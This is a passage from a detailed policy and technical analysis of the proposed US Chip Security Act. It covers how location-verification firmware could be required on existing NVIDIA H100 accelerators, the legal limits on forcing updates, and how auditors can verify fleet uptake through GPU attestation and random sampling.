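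This omission matters most for old hardware. Suppose a bankrupt neocloud in Malaysia wants to sell 64 H100s to a local university, and Commerce requires a location check in firmware. Only NVIDIA can supply firmware that the GPUs will accept, and NVIDIA isn't a party to the sale. If the rule put the duty on the seller alone, the sale couldn't go ahead unless NVIDIA had chosen to publish suitable firmware for the H100.

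A workable rule would have to require the vendor to publish signed firmware for each covered chip model still in use, and require the person transferring a chip to install that firmware and keep evidence of the installation. The amendment seems to allow both requirements.

A breach would violate the Export Control Reform Act. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. At Burga's price of $25,000 per chip, a sale of the example fleet would be worth about $205 million, so the civil penalty could reach $410 million. Updating the fleet would cost about $33,000 in lost rent, so the penalty is reason enough for a lawful company covered by the rule to update.

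### How the requirement changed between versions

The March 2026 wording below comes from passages of the committee's text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

| | May 2025 Senate bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether the chip has been illegally diverted | The same as in March |
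| Can on-site audits be enough? | Apparently not | Yes, if Commerce accepts them | Yes, if Commerce accepts them |
| Limits on what Commerce can demand | Techniques feasible at enactment | Feasible techniques, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Feasible techniques, consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress |

The largest change is in what counts as compliance. The 2025 bill required chips to have location verification before export or transfer, which for an H100 would almost certainly have meant new software or firmware. The June text lists several alternatives. Auditors can count the chips on site. A company headquartered in the United States can attest that it has all its chips, provided it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. This attestation is a statement by the company, unlike the signed evidence a chip produces. Timing messages from a trusted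 server are another option, and Commerce can approve further methods.

An American cloud company with data centers in Malaysia could therefore comply without touching its firmware. A Malaysian neocloud could do the same if Commerce accepted audits there. The Secretary may vary the mechanism by region and company, so Commerce could accept audits in Japan but demand firmware checks in Malaysia. Those choices would determine whether the Act leads to any governance firmware.

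The softer provisions predate the committee vote. A draft that the House Rules Committee posted in July 2025 listed on-site audits, and an amendment it posted at the end of August allowed a year (House Rules Committee, 2025).

Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". A company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. With accelerators, the greater danger is that the company brings missing chips back just for the audit, or shows the auditors different ones. Unannounced visits and serial number checks would reduce much of this risk, and the June text does not stop Commerce from requiring them.

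#### Reporting of tampering

The 2025 bill required anyone with a license or other authorization to export or transfer a covered chip to report promptly to the Commerce Department any credible information that the chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. Tampering included attempts to disable or spoof the location check.

Under the June amendment, the department's final rule "may include", but doesn't have to include, a duty to report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering. People would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This is sensible for honest operators, because a failed network card or a reinstalled server can stop a location check from working as completely as a smuggler can.

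Neither text contains a separate ban on tampering. If an operator installed a location check to complete a transfer, then disabled it a week later by rolling back the firmware, Commerce could probably argue that the chip was no longer "secured" as the law requires. The department would do better to write the ban into its rule and state how long the mechanism has to stay in place.

#### What the amendment would leave out

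The June text also says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, or any other mechanism that may hinder the chip's functions. Firmware that halts an accelerator when its license expires would hinder them. The Act therefore does not mandate the offline licensing that Petrie proposed, although this clause does not take away any power the department has under other laws. The text also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, which leaves software, firmware and inspection for chips already sold.

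The 2025 bill went further, calling for Commerce to study ways of verifying what a chip is computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warned that an attacker could use such a mechanism to disrupt or disable chips in American and allied systems. The June list omits both subjects, and the amendment provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. This answers the strongest part of the objection, but a location check could still contain a flaw that reveals where a government keeps its chips.

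#### A possible timetable

If the president signed the June text on December 31, 2026, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Latest date | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| July 29, 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| September 27, 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
| December 31, 2027 | Publish the final rule and have the requirement in place |
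| December 31, 2028 | Finish its first assessment of stronger mechanisms |
| December 31, 2030 | Require stronger mechanisms from that assessment, if it chooses to |

The 2025 bill would have imposed its requirement by June 29, 2027. The longer schedule leaves only 95 days between the proposed and final rules, and the final rule is due on the same day as the requirement. Unless Commerce finished early or allowed time to comply, sellers of used chips would have no time to prepare. Meta needed about four months for a network-card update, so a six-month grace period for chips already in use would be reasonable.

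### Would a firmware check count as feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". That claim could become a legal argument as well as a lobbying one, because every version of the bill limits the Commerce Department to techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. If firmware checks were infeasible then, the department would have to rely on audits.

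According to Newsroom America, Representative Foster said that NVIDIA had privately called the bill's tracking requirements doable. This doesn't quite contradict the association's view, because Foster was describing what one company said about its own ability, while the association speaks for many chip companies and doubts a requirement that would apply to all of them. Neither source is neutral, since Foster wants the bill to pass and the association's members would have to pay for compliance.

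NVIDIA has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, so it would struggle to argue in a rulemaking that location estimates are infeasible. But the bill calls for reliable verification, and the tool can't back its estimates with signed evidence on Hopper GPUs such as the H100. A vendor could truthfully say that location checks are feasible on Blackwell but still unproven on the H100. The Commerce Department would then have a good reason to accept audits for older chips, without changing their firmware.

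### Export licenses, software and repairs

The Commerce Department already has some power over installed chips through its export licenses. It can attach conditions to a license, such as limits on resale or a duty to report, and breaking a condition is a violation. It can also revise, suspend or revoke a license. A license could require the buyer to install location firmware when NVIDIA publishes it and to keep the chips on a supported version afterwards.

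Many existing chips were sold without an export license, so they carry no license conditions. From late 2023, exporters needed a license to send H100s to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, but generally not to send them to Singapore or Malaysia. An operator in Riyadh may be bound by license conditions from 2024, while a competitor in Kuala Lumpur with the same servers has none. When the competitor needs a license for its next purchase, Commerce could make that license conditional on updating the chips it already has.

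The license holder is usually the exporter, which has to pass the license conditions on to the buyer and the operator. If nobody tells a second-hand buyer about a condition, that buyer may not know that the firmware needs updating and is a poor target for punishment. Putting the condition in each sales contract and keeping a list of the serial numbers of the chips it covers would reduce this problem.

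The Commerce Department can restrict a single company's exports without issuing a general rule. In April 2025 it told NVIDIA by letter that exports of the H20 to China would need a license. The letter stopped future shipments but did not affect H20s already in Chinese data centers.

Guidance has less force than a letter or a license condition. In its May 2026 guidance, the department can explain how it interprets the existing export rules, but it can't add a duty to update chips already in use if the rules contain none. An operator that receives a demand based on that guidance should ask which regulation or license condition requires the update.

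Export law is stricter about chips that were exported illegally. One of its general prohibitions bars people from buying, using, storing or servicing an item when they know that its export broke the rules. Anyone who knowingly runs a smuggled H100 is therefore already breaking US law, with or without a location check. A duty to update the firmware would add little, because smuggled chips are hard to find and the people who have them are hard to reach.

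#### Withholding software or service

A government could also restrict what a chip needs after it is installed. The MATCH Act, one of the other bills in the defense negotiations, would do this for chipmaking machines. Faisal reports that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. Those machines need regular visits from the maker's engineers, but an H100 can run for years without one, so the same restriction would hurt its operator much less.

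New drivers are a more promising target. But US export rules mostly exempt software that a company publishes for anyone to download, as NVIDIA does with its data-center drivers. To restrict them, either the Commerce Department would have to narrow that exemption or NVIDIA would have to put its drivers behind a customer login. Copies would still circulate, and the restriction would most inconvenience universities and small companies that bought their chips lawfully.

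The June text would cover replacement boards without any new restriction. Each new board that crosses a border to reach an operator is an export or a re-export, so it would need its own mechanism. If the example fleet were in Malaysia, the Act would cover the roughly 410 replacement boards it received each year, but not the rest of the fleet.

### Legal limits on forcing an update

#### Ownership and contract

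An operator that buys an H100 owns the board but has only a license to use the firmware. Owning the board normally includes the right to leave it unchanged. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company that sells a patented product can't then use its patent to control what the buyer does with it. The company can still enforce promises in a sales contract, but only against the buyer that made them. NVIDIA could hold a neocloud to a promise to install updates, but would have trouble enforcing that promise against a university that later bought the neocloud's GPUs.

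An operator's contracts may conflict with a legal duty to install the firmware. A cloud company may have promised customers notice before maintenance, or agreed not to disclose where their data is processed. If the servers are leased, the leasing company owns the boards and may forbid changes that can't be undone, such as an update that burns a fuse. An operator should check these contracts before it promises a regulator an installation date.

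#### Computer-misuse law

A vendor that installed firmware without asking the owner could be committing a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids knowingly sending code that damages a computer, if the damage is intentional and unauthorized, and "damage" includes impairing a system's availability. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar offense. A harmless location check might not count as damage, but firmware that halted an unlicensed accelerator very likely would.

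Printer owners sued HP under the U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other laws after a 2016 firmware update made some of its printers reject other companies' ink cartridges. HP settled for $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. That was a small sum for HP, but an operator with thousands of idle GPUs could claim much larger losses than a printer owner.

Consent is the vendor's best protection. An operator that installs a driver has agreed to receive its GSP firmware, but a court might doubt that the operator also agreed to a location check that the release notes never mentioned. For that reason, and because operators would eventually find the check anyway, a vendor should document it plainly.

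Governments have more legal power than vendors to change software on other people's machines. In 2021 a US court allowed the FBI to delete malicious software from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers without first asking their owners. The FBI had a warrant, the servers were in the United States, and criminals had already broken into them. Updating a healthy H100 after its owner has declined is a different situation. The precedent would not help in Malaysia, where an American warrant has no force.

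#### Consumer and product-security rules

Many rules on unwanted updates are meant to protect consumers, so they do little for a company with 1,024 servers. The PlayStation 3 owners who sued Sony relied partly on consumer protection laws. European Union rules on digital purchases restrict changes that leave a consumer worse off, but a business customer has to negotiate that protection itself.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers business equipment. From December 11, 2027, its main requirements apply to manufacturers of most hardware and software that can connect to a network. Where technically feasible, these manufacturers must provide security updates separately from updates that add functions. A vendor that put a new location check and an urgent security fix in a single VBIOS might have to explain why it couldn't separate them.

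This protection is uncertain for an H100 sold in 2024. Products on the market before the December 2027 date come under the main requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A security fix normally doesn't count as a substantial modification, but a new function might, so adding the location check could itself bring an old accelerator under the law.

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires cloud and data-center companies to manage their security risks, which can include installing important fixes. An operator in Frankfurt could therefore have a duty to install the security fixes in a release but not the governance changes, and would want the two packaged separately.

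#### A law could still require it

These limits don't stop a legislature from ordering owners to modify equipment they already have. Aviation offers a close parallel. In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration ruled that, from January 1, 2020, aircraft flying in most controlled airspace had to carry equipment that broadcasts their position. The rule covered aircraft that people had owned for decades, and owners paid for the equipment. Owners who refused had to keep their aircraft out of that airspace.

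A chip law could copy this by making it illegal to operate a large cluster without an approved location check. A two-hour update is a light burden by the standards of aviation rules, though an American owner might still complain that the government was taking property without compensation. The Chip Security Act instead ties its requirement to trade, which suits an export-control law but doesn't cover chips that stay where they are. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, also described its aim in terms of exports, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" (quoted in Faisal).

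The aviation rule also gave owners almost ten years to comply, which is longer than most H100s would last. Regulators later let government aircraft switch off the broadcasts on sensitive missions. A rule for accelerators would need a similar exemption, since many classified clusters could not answer a location check.

If chips are outside the United States, the country they are in would normally have to impose any duty to operate them with approved firmware. The US government claims continuing authority over American-designed chips abroad, but it depends on other countries to inspect sites and collect evidence. Malaysia, for example, could impose the duty on every data center within its borders with an ordinary statute. For chips that stay in one country, an agreement with a handful of host countries would achieve more than another amendment to the American export rules.

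### When another country objects to the feature

China's summons of NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20 shows how a government might resist. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued it about two weeks after NVIDIA said it would resume sales of the chip. The regulator cited China's cybersecurity, data-security and personal-information laws and demanded an explanation with supporting documents. It referred to calls in the US Congress for tracking and to claims by American experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor with the summons, and NVIDIA denied that there was one.

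The inquiry concerned a possible feature, since the Chip Security Act was then only a bill introduced less than three months earlier. A vendor's truthful denial that its chips have the feature may not be enough if a foreign law could order the vendor to add it in a later update. The ability to update a chip remotely or through a routine driver then becomes a reason for suspicion. An operator in China could reasonably stop updating its drivers, for the same reason that an operator elsewhere might refuse a location check.

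China can do more than ask questions. In May 2023, after a security review, the same regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker. China's data-security law also forbids organizations from giving data stored in the country to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval, and its anti-sanctions law forbids them from helping to carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory. A Chinese operator that sent GPU serial numbers and locations to the US Commerce Department could break the data-security law, and perhaps the anti-sanctions law too.

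In July 2026 Beijing objected again, denouncing the move to add the Chip Security Act and the two other chip bills to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### What an operator can do about conflicting laws

Suppose a cloud company runs H100s in Singapore and H20s in Shanghai. Suppose also that the US Commerce Department makes a firmware location check a condition of the company's next license for Singapore, while Chinese regulators forbid the check in Shanghai. The company can obey both by treating the two sites as separate fleets, each with its own disk images, update schedule and staff permissions. It should also stop moving boards between them, because every move would be a re-export and could bring a chip into a country where its firmware breaks the rules.

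The H100 and the H20 are both Hopper GPUs and use the same drivers, so a check in their shared GSP firmware would reach China with the next driver update. To keep the check out of China, NVIDIA would have to sign a second version without it. If that version also ran on H100s, operators anywhere could install it to avoid the check while staying fully patched. NVIDIA could prevent this by making the second version start only on the H20, but that would not help if two countries made opposite demands about the same model.

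It may be simpler for an operator to ask for a different mechanism than for different firmware. Under the June text, Commerce must propose flexible arrangements for countries whose laws restrict the export of data. An operator could offer audits by a local firm that reports only whether the number of chips is correct, so that no serial numbers leave the country. It should get both governments to agree in writing before the deadline, since neither is likely to accept the other's law as an excuse afterwards. US courts have long held that a foreign ban on disclosure doesn't automatically excuse a company from an American order, although they may take the ban into account.

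Sometimes two states' demands can't be reconciled. One may require a signed report from each chip, while the other may treat any such report as espionage. The operator then has to choose which penalty to accept or which market to leave. It might leave one country by selling its fleet there to a local company, but under the June text that sale would be an in-country transfer, so the chips would first need an approved mechanism. For now, the operator could keep running its old chips without breaking either country's rules, as long as it didn't sell or move them.

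## How to check whether a fleet has taken the update

A regulator that requires governance firmware needs a way to tell who has installed it. Attestation is better evidence than an operator's own list of firmware versions, which the operator could edit. In attestation, the chip signs a statement of its firmware version with a key that the operator can't read. Each attestation covers only one chip, so the regulator also needs to know how many to expect.

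### Attesting one H100

NVIDIA designed GPU attestation for confidential computing, so that a customer renting a GPU could check it before sending it secret data. A regulator's auditor can run the same check. The steps below follow NVIDIA's 2023 paper on the H100's confidential computing and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), for which Gu, Valdez and colleagues extracted the attestation reports and certificates from an H100.

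1. The auditor generates a nonce, which is a random number for one use only, and sends it to the operator.
2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the GPU. The GPU puts it in a report with 64 measurements, each containing a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration.
3. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key, which it derives from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of some of its firmware.
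4. The auditor checks a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to this particular chip and the chip to NVIDIA. The last is NVIDIA's root certificate, and the auditor uses its own copy in case a modified driver supplies a false one.
5. The auditor asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether the certificates are still valid, then checks the report's signature and nonce.
6. The auditor reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions, and compares them with the measurements.

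The nonce shows that the report is recent. Without it, an operator could attest on the day it installed the update, roll back the next day and show auditors the saved report for years. The auditor therefore has to choose the nonce and should insist on a quick reply. Updating a DGX H100's GPU tray takes about 11 minutes plus a restart, so if a GPU answers an unannounced request within 10 minutes, its VBIOS was already installed when the request arrived. GSP firmware is harder to verify this way because the operator can change it by restarting the driver.

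Many H100s may not be set up to produce attestation reports. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* covers reports from GPUs in confidential computing mode, which a company that trains its own models may never have turned on. Switching modes requires resetting the GPU, so the operator has to stop whatever is running on it. NVIDIA's newer command-line tool can collect evidence outside this mode, but a regulator should confirm with NVIDIA that this works on the H100 before relying on it, since Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on newer generations.

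Old firmware can evidently produce an attestation report, even in a combination that NVIDIA no longer supports. Gu and colleagues used VBIOS 96.00.61.00.01, which is below the minimum NVIDIA now sets for confidential computing, with drivers from 2024 and early 2025. An operator that has refused updates might argue that the raised minimum makes its firmware too old to attest, but this result is evidence against that.

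### How the auditor learns that firmware is old

An H100 running firmware from 2024 can pass attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference service, NVIDIA generates reference values whenever it builds a driver or VBIOS. A genuine old release matches the values generated for it. The sample request in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* is for driver 535.104.05, an early release of the R535 branch. An operator that had never installed a location check could therefore truthfully tell a regulator that all its GPUs passed attestation.

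The auditor has to look at the version numbers as well as the overall result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields a verifier returns, including the driver version, the VBIOS version, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. A rule should specify a minimum version for each piece of firmware containing the governance function, and the auditor can then compare the reported versions with those minimums.

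NVIDIA can also withdraw a release by revoking the certificate that signed its reference values. When a verifier finds the revocation, the driver or VBIOS is "no longer usable" and the user has to switch to another version, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python tools. The release is unusable only for attestation. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which produces a warning. Its compatibility page has a column for the reference status of each supported combination of VBIOS and driver.

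NVIDIA could revoke the references for every release that lacks a location check, but that would confuse others who rely on attestation. The regulator can get the same information by setting a minimum version in its own rule.

### Online, local and disconnected checks

The simplest way to run the comparison is through NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The operator's software sends it the report, the certificates and the nonce, and the service returns a signed result with an expiry time. To prevent replays, NVIDIA designed each instance of the service to store each nonce for 24 hours and reject a second request that uses it for the same device. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require an access key from August 15, so whoever runs the check needs an NVIDIA account.

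The online service applies NVIDIA's policy on which mismatches to accept. A regulator that wants to make that decision itself can run a local verifier, which does the comparison on the regulator's computer. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the local verifier still uses NVIDIA's online services for reference values and revocation checks. The regulator therefore depends on NVIDIA in either case to define genuine firmware.

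An air-gapped cluster can't reach these services. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, operators of such clusters who have an agreement with NVIDIA can use Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of the reference and revocation data on their premises. The copies may be out of date, so a local check could accept a release that NVIDIA has since revoked.

For an occasional audit, it would be better to verify the reports outside the site. NVIDIA's tools use 32-byte nonces, so nonces for all 8,192 GPUs in the example fleet would total 262 kilobytes. Staff could carry the nonces in on a drive and bring out the signed reports for the auditor to check against current data, but the site's security officers might need days to approve the outgoing files. The operator would then have time to install the update for the audit and remove it afterwards, unless an inspector was present when the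 GPUs signed the reports.

### What a pass proves

A pass proves that one chip was running a specific, genuine version of the firmware when it signed the report. The operator could restart the driver with older GSP firmware an hour later. If the update raised the minimum version set in the chip's fuses, one pass is lasting evidence for the firmware those fuses protect. Without anti-rollback, the auditor has to keep checking at times the operator can't predict, because the operator could switch to the new firmware just before a scheduled check. If a GPU ran the old firmware half the time, five checks at random times would have a 97% chance of catching it.

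The result also covers only what the GPU measures. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user found that a modified kernel driver passed and concluded that the driver would have to be verified through attestation of the server's main processor. Intel describes using its own verification service alongside NVIDIA's. If a vendor put a location function in the kernel driver, a regulator would need attestation from both the GPU and the main processor. If the function were a firmware setting, the vendor would have to include that setting in the GPU's measurements, or a chip with the function switched off could pass.

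Attestation also doesn't show where a chip is. A GPU in Shenzhen could sign a report and its owner could send it to the auditor through a server in Malaysia. The auditor would correctly conclude that the GPU had the new firmware, but would have to time messages to and from it or visit the site to find out that it had moved.

### Memory repairs that look like tampering

Some honest operators' H100s failed attestation because NVIDIA's diagnostics had repaired them. The fuses that switch off a faulty memory channel also change the GPU's measurements, and drivers older than 550.127.05 did not recognize the change as legitimate.

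NVIDIA's advisory lists five affected drivers, from 550.54.14 to 550.113. NVIDIA says the failures are not a security vulnerability and recommends installing 550.127.05 or later. It also suggests that customers cite the advisory when explaining a failure to their security teams, who would otherwise see only a message about mismatched measurements.

NVIDIA doesn't say how many GPUs have had this repair. Suppose 2% of the example fleet, or about 164 GPUs, had been repaired this way and the operator still used one of the affected drivers. A random check of 299 GPUs would then produce about six failures on average, with a 99.8% chance of at least one. A regulator that fined operators for a single failure would almost certainly fine this operator, even if every GPU had the required VBIOS.

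A dishonest operator could blame a repair for a real mismatch, so the rule should require a second test. The operator installs driver 550.127.05 or later, and the auditor sends a new nonce. If the repair caused the failure, the GPU should now pass. NVIDIA's Python tool also reports the positions of the mismatched measurements, so the auditor can compare their pattern with that on GPUs with documented repairs.

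Failures have other innocent causes too:

| What the auditor sees | Possible innocent cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements don't match | A memory repair, or a GPU left in developer-tools mode | Update the driver or change the mode, then attest again |
| No reference values for the version | NVIDIA hasn't published them | Ask NVIDIA for the file |
| The reference has lost its validity | NVIDIA withdrew the release after the operator installed it | Install a supported release |
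| The request times out | A network fault | Try again |

The missing-file problem has happened with the H200, another Hopper GPU. In the developer-forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer pointed to a report that NVIDIA's service had no reference file for one H200 VBIOS version, though it did have one for what appeared to be a newer version.

When attestation shows a mismatch, NVIDIA advises users to reset the device, reload the driver and attest again. This is good advice for a customer, but it gives an operator under investigation a chance to change the firmware. The auditor should save the first signed report before agreeing to a reset. A rule could then give the operator 30 days to clear the failure and require a visit from an inspector if the GPU still fails.

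### How many GPUs to check

Where attestation works remotely, the auditor should check every GPU. Even if each server in the example fleet spent half an hour changing modes and producing reports, the fleet would lose 4,096 GPU-hours, a quarter of the GPU-hours needed to install the update. Random sampling is more useful for site visits, where an inspector has to find each board.

Suppose a share *p* of the fleet is unpatched and the inspector checks *n* GPUs at random. The chance that one check misses the unpatched GPUs is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* checks miss them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less:

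*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1% are unpatched, the formula gives 298.1, so the inspector needs 299 checks. If 5% are unpatched, 59 are enough.

| Share unpatched | Checks in a very large fleet | Unpatched GPUs in the example fleet | Checks in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 410 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 82 | 293 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 | 2,558 |
| A single GPU | Not applicable | 1 | 7,783 |

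The formula assumes that the fleet is very large or that the inspector might pick the same GPU twice. In a fleet of 8,192, checking each GPU only once slightly reduces the number of checks needed, as the last column shows. Fleet size makes little difference unless the inspector is looking for only a few chips. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular GPU, the inspector has to check 95% of the fleet.

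If an inspector checks 299 GPUs and finds none unpatched, the fleet may still contain some. This would happen about one time in 20 if 1% of the fleet were unpatched. Finding one unpatched GPU doesn't show how many others there are, so the inspector would then check more.

The formula also assumes that each check is a separate random draw. NVIDIA's tool updates all eight GPUs in a DGX tray together, so if one has an old VBIOS, the other seven probably do too. Checking all 304 GPUs in 38 randomly chosen servers may save time, but for finding an old VBIOS it is closer to 38 checks than to 304. If 1% of the servers were unpatched, an inspector would have only about a 32% chance of finding one this way. Checking one GPU in each of 299 randomly chosen servers would be better.

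#### Why the operator must not choose

The arithmetic doesn't apply if the operator picks the sample. With 82 unpatched GPUs, the operator can offer 299 of the other 8,110, and the inspector will have no chance of finding a problem. Drawing at random from the operator's own list doesn't help, because the operator can leave the 82 off it. The inspector should draw from the vendor's sales records and reveal the chosen serial numbers only on arrival.

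Replacing sampled GPUs causes the same problem. A random sample of 299 GPUs from this fleet would include about three unpatched ones on average. If the inspector picked another GPU whenever the operator said one was broken, the operator could avoid detection with about three false claims. The inspector should count an unavailable GPU as unverified and find out what happened to it.

### Chips that don't answer

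An uptake figure based only on the chips that respond can be badly misleading, since a diverted chip is unlikely to respond. The auditor should start from a list of every chip the operator ought to have.

1. Combine the sales records of the vendor and the server makers, then add known resales, returns and replacements.
2. Send a fresh nonce for every chip on the list, and repeat the request over several days to allow for maintenance and network faults.
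3. Match the device identity in each report to the list. An unexpected identity may belong to a replacement board or an unreported purchase.
4. Ask the operator to account for each silent chip by serial number, with evidence.
5. Visit the site to check the explanations, along with a random sample of the chips that answered.

NVIDIA has the technical means to do the matching. Each GPU has a permanent identifier and its own identity certificate, and NVIDIA's attestation results include a device ID. NVIDIA would have to link these IDs to the serial numbers of the boards it sold, and it would also need records from companies such as Dell, which sell its GPUs inside their own servers.

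In the example fleet, suppose that 3% of the GPUs are silent. That is about 246 GPUs, leaving 7,946 that answer. The operator might account for them as follows:

| Operator's explanation | GPUs | Evidence to ask for | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 70 | Repair tickets and return records | Ask the vendor or repair shop to confirm, and inspect boards still on site |
| In storage | 40 | An inventory with serial numbers | Put the boards in a test server and attest them |
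| Air-gapped | 80 | The owner's approval and the site's location | Carry in nonces, with a cleared inspector present |
| Working but not set up to attest | 16 | Server logs and settings | Fix the setup and attest them |
| Resold | 24 | The contract and the buyer's name | Contact the buyer and attest them there |
| No explanation | 16 | None so far | Investigate possible diversion |

The auditor can test some of these explanations with arithmetic before the visit. If 5% of the operator's boards fail each year and a replacement takes eight weeks, about 63 will be out of service at any time. A claim of 70 failed boards is therefore believable, but a claim of 200 would need a good explanation, such as a recent cooling failure.

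Now suppose that 7,600 of the 7,946 GPUs that answered have the required firmware. The operator might report an uptake of 95.6%, but the confirmed uptake across all 8,192 GPUs is only 92.8%. Actual uptake could be as high as 95.8% if all the silent GPUs have the firmware. If the rule required 95%, the auditor would need to follow up on the silent GPUs to tell whether the operator had met it.

The inspector should look for all 246 silent chips instead of sampling them. If the 16 unexplained GPUs are the only ones missing, a random check of 299 chips from the whole list has about a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Checking every silent chip covers all 16 with fewer checks. The inspector still needs to randomly sample the chips that answer, because someone may have moved a chip and be relaying its reports. At the site, the inspector can disconnect a server from the network, attach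 a laptop and attest the GPU directly, which makes relaying much harder.

Many explanations will be mundane, such as a mistyped serial number, a board returned under the wrong name or a server forgotten in a warehouse. The regulator should therefore set a deadline for finding the last 16 accelerators and treat them as diverted only after it passes. If they don't turn up, NVIDIA could revoke their identity certificates. The accelerators would still run, but they would fail attestation for any later customer who checked.
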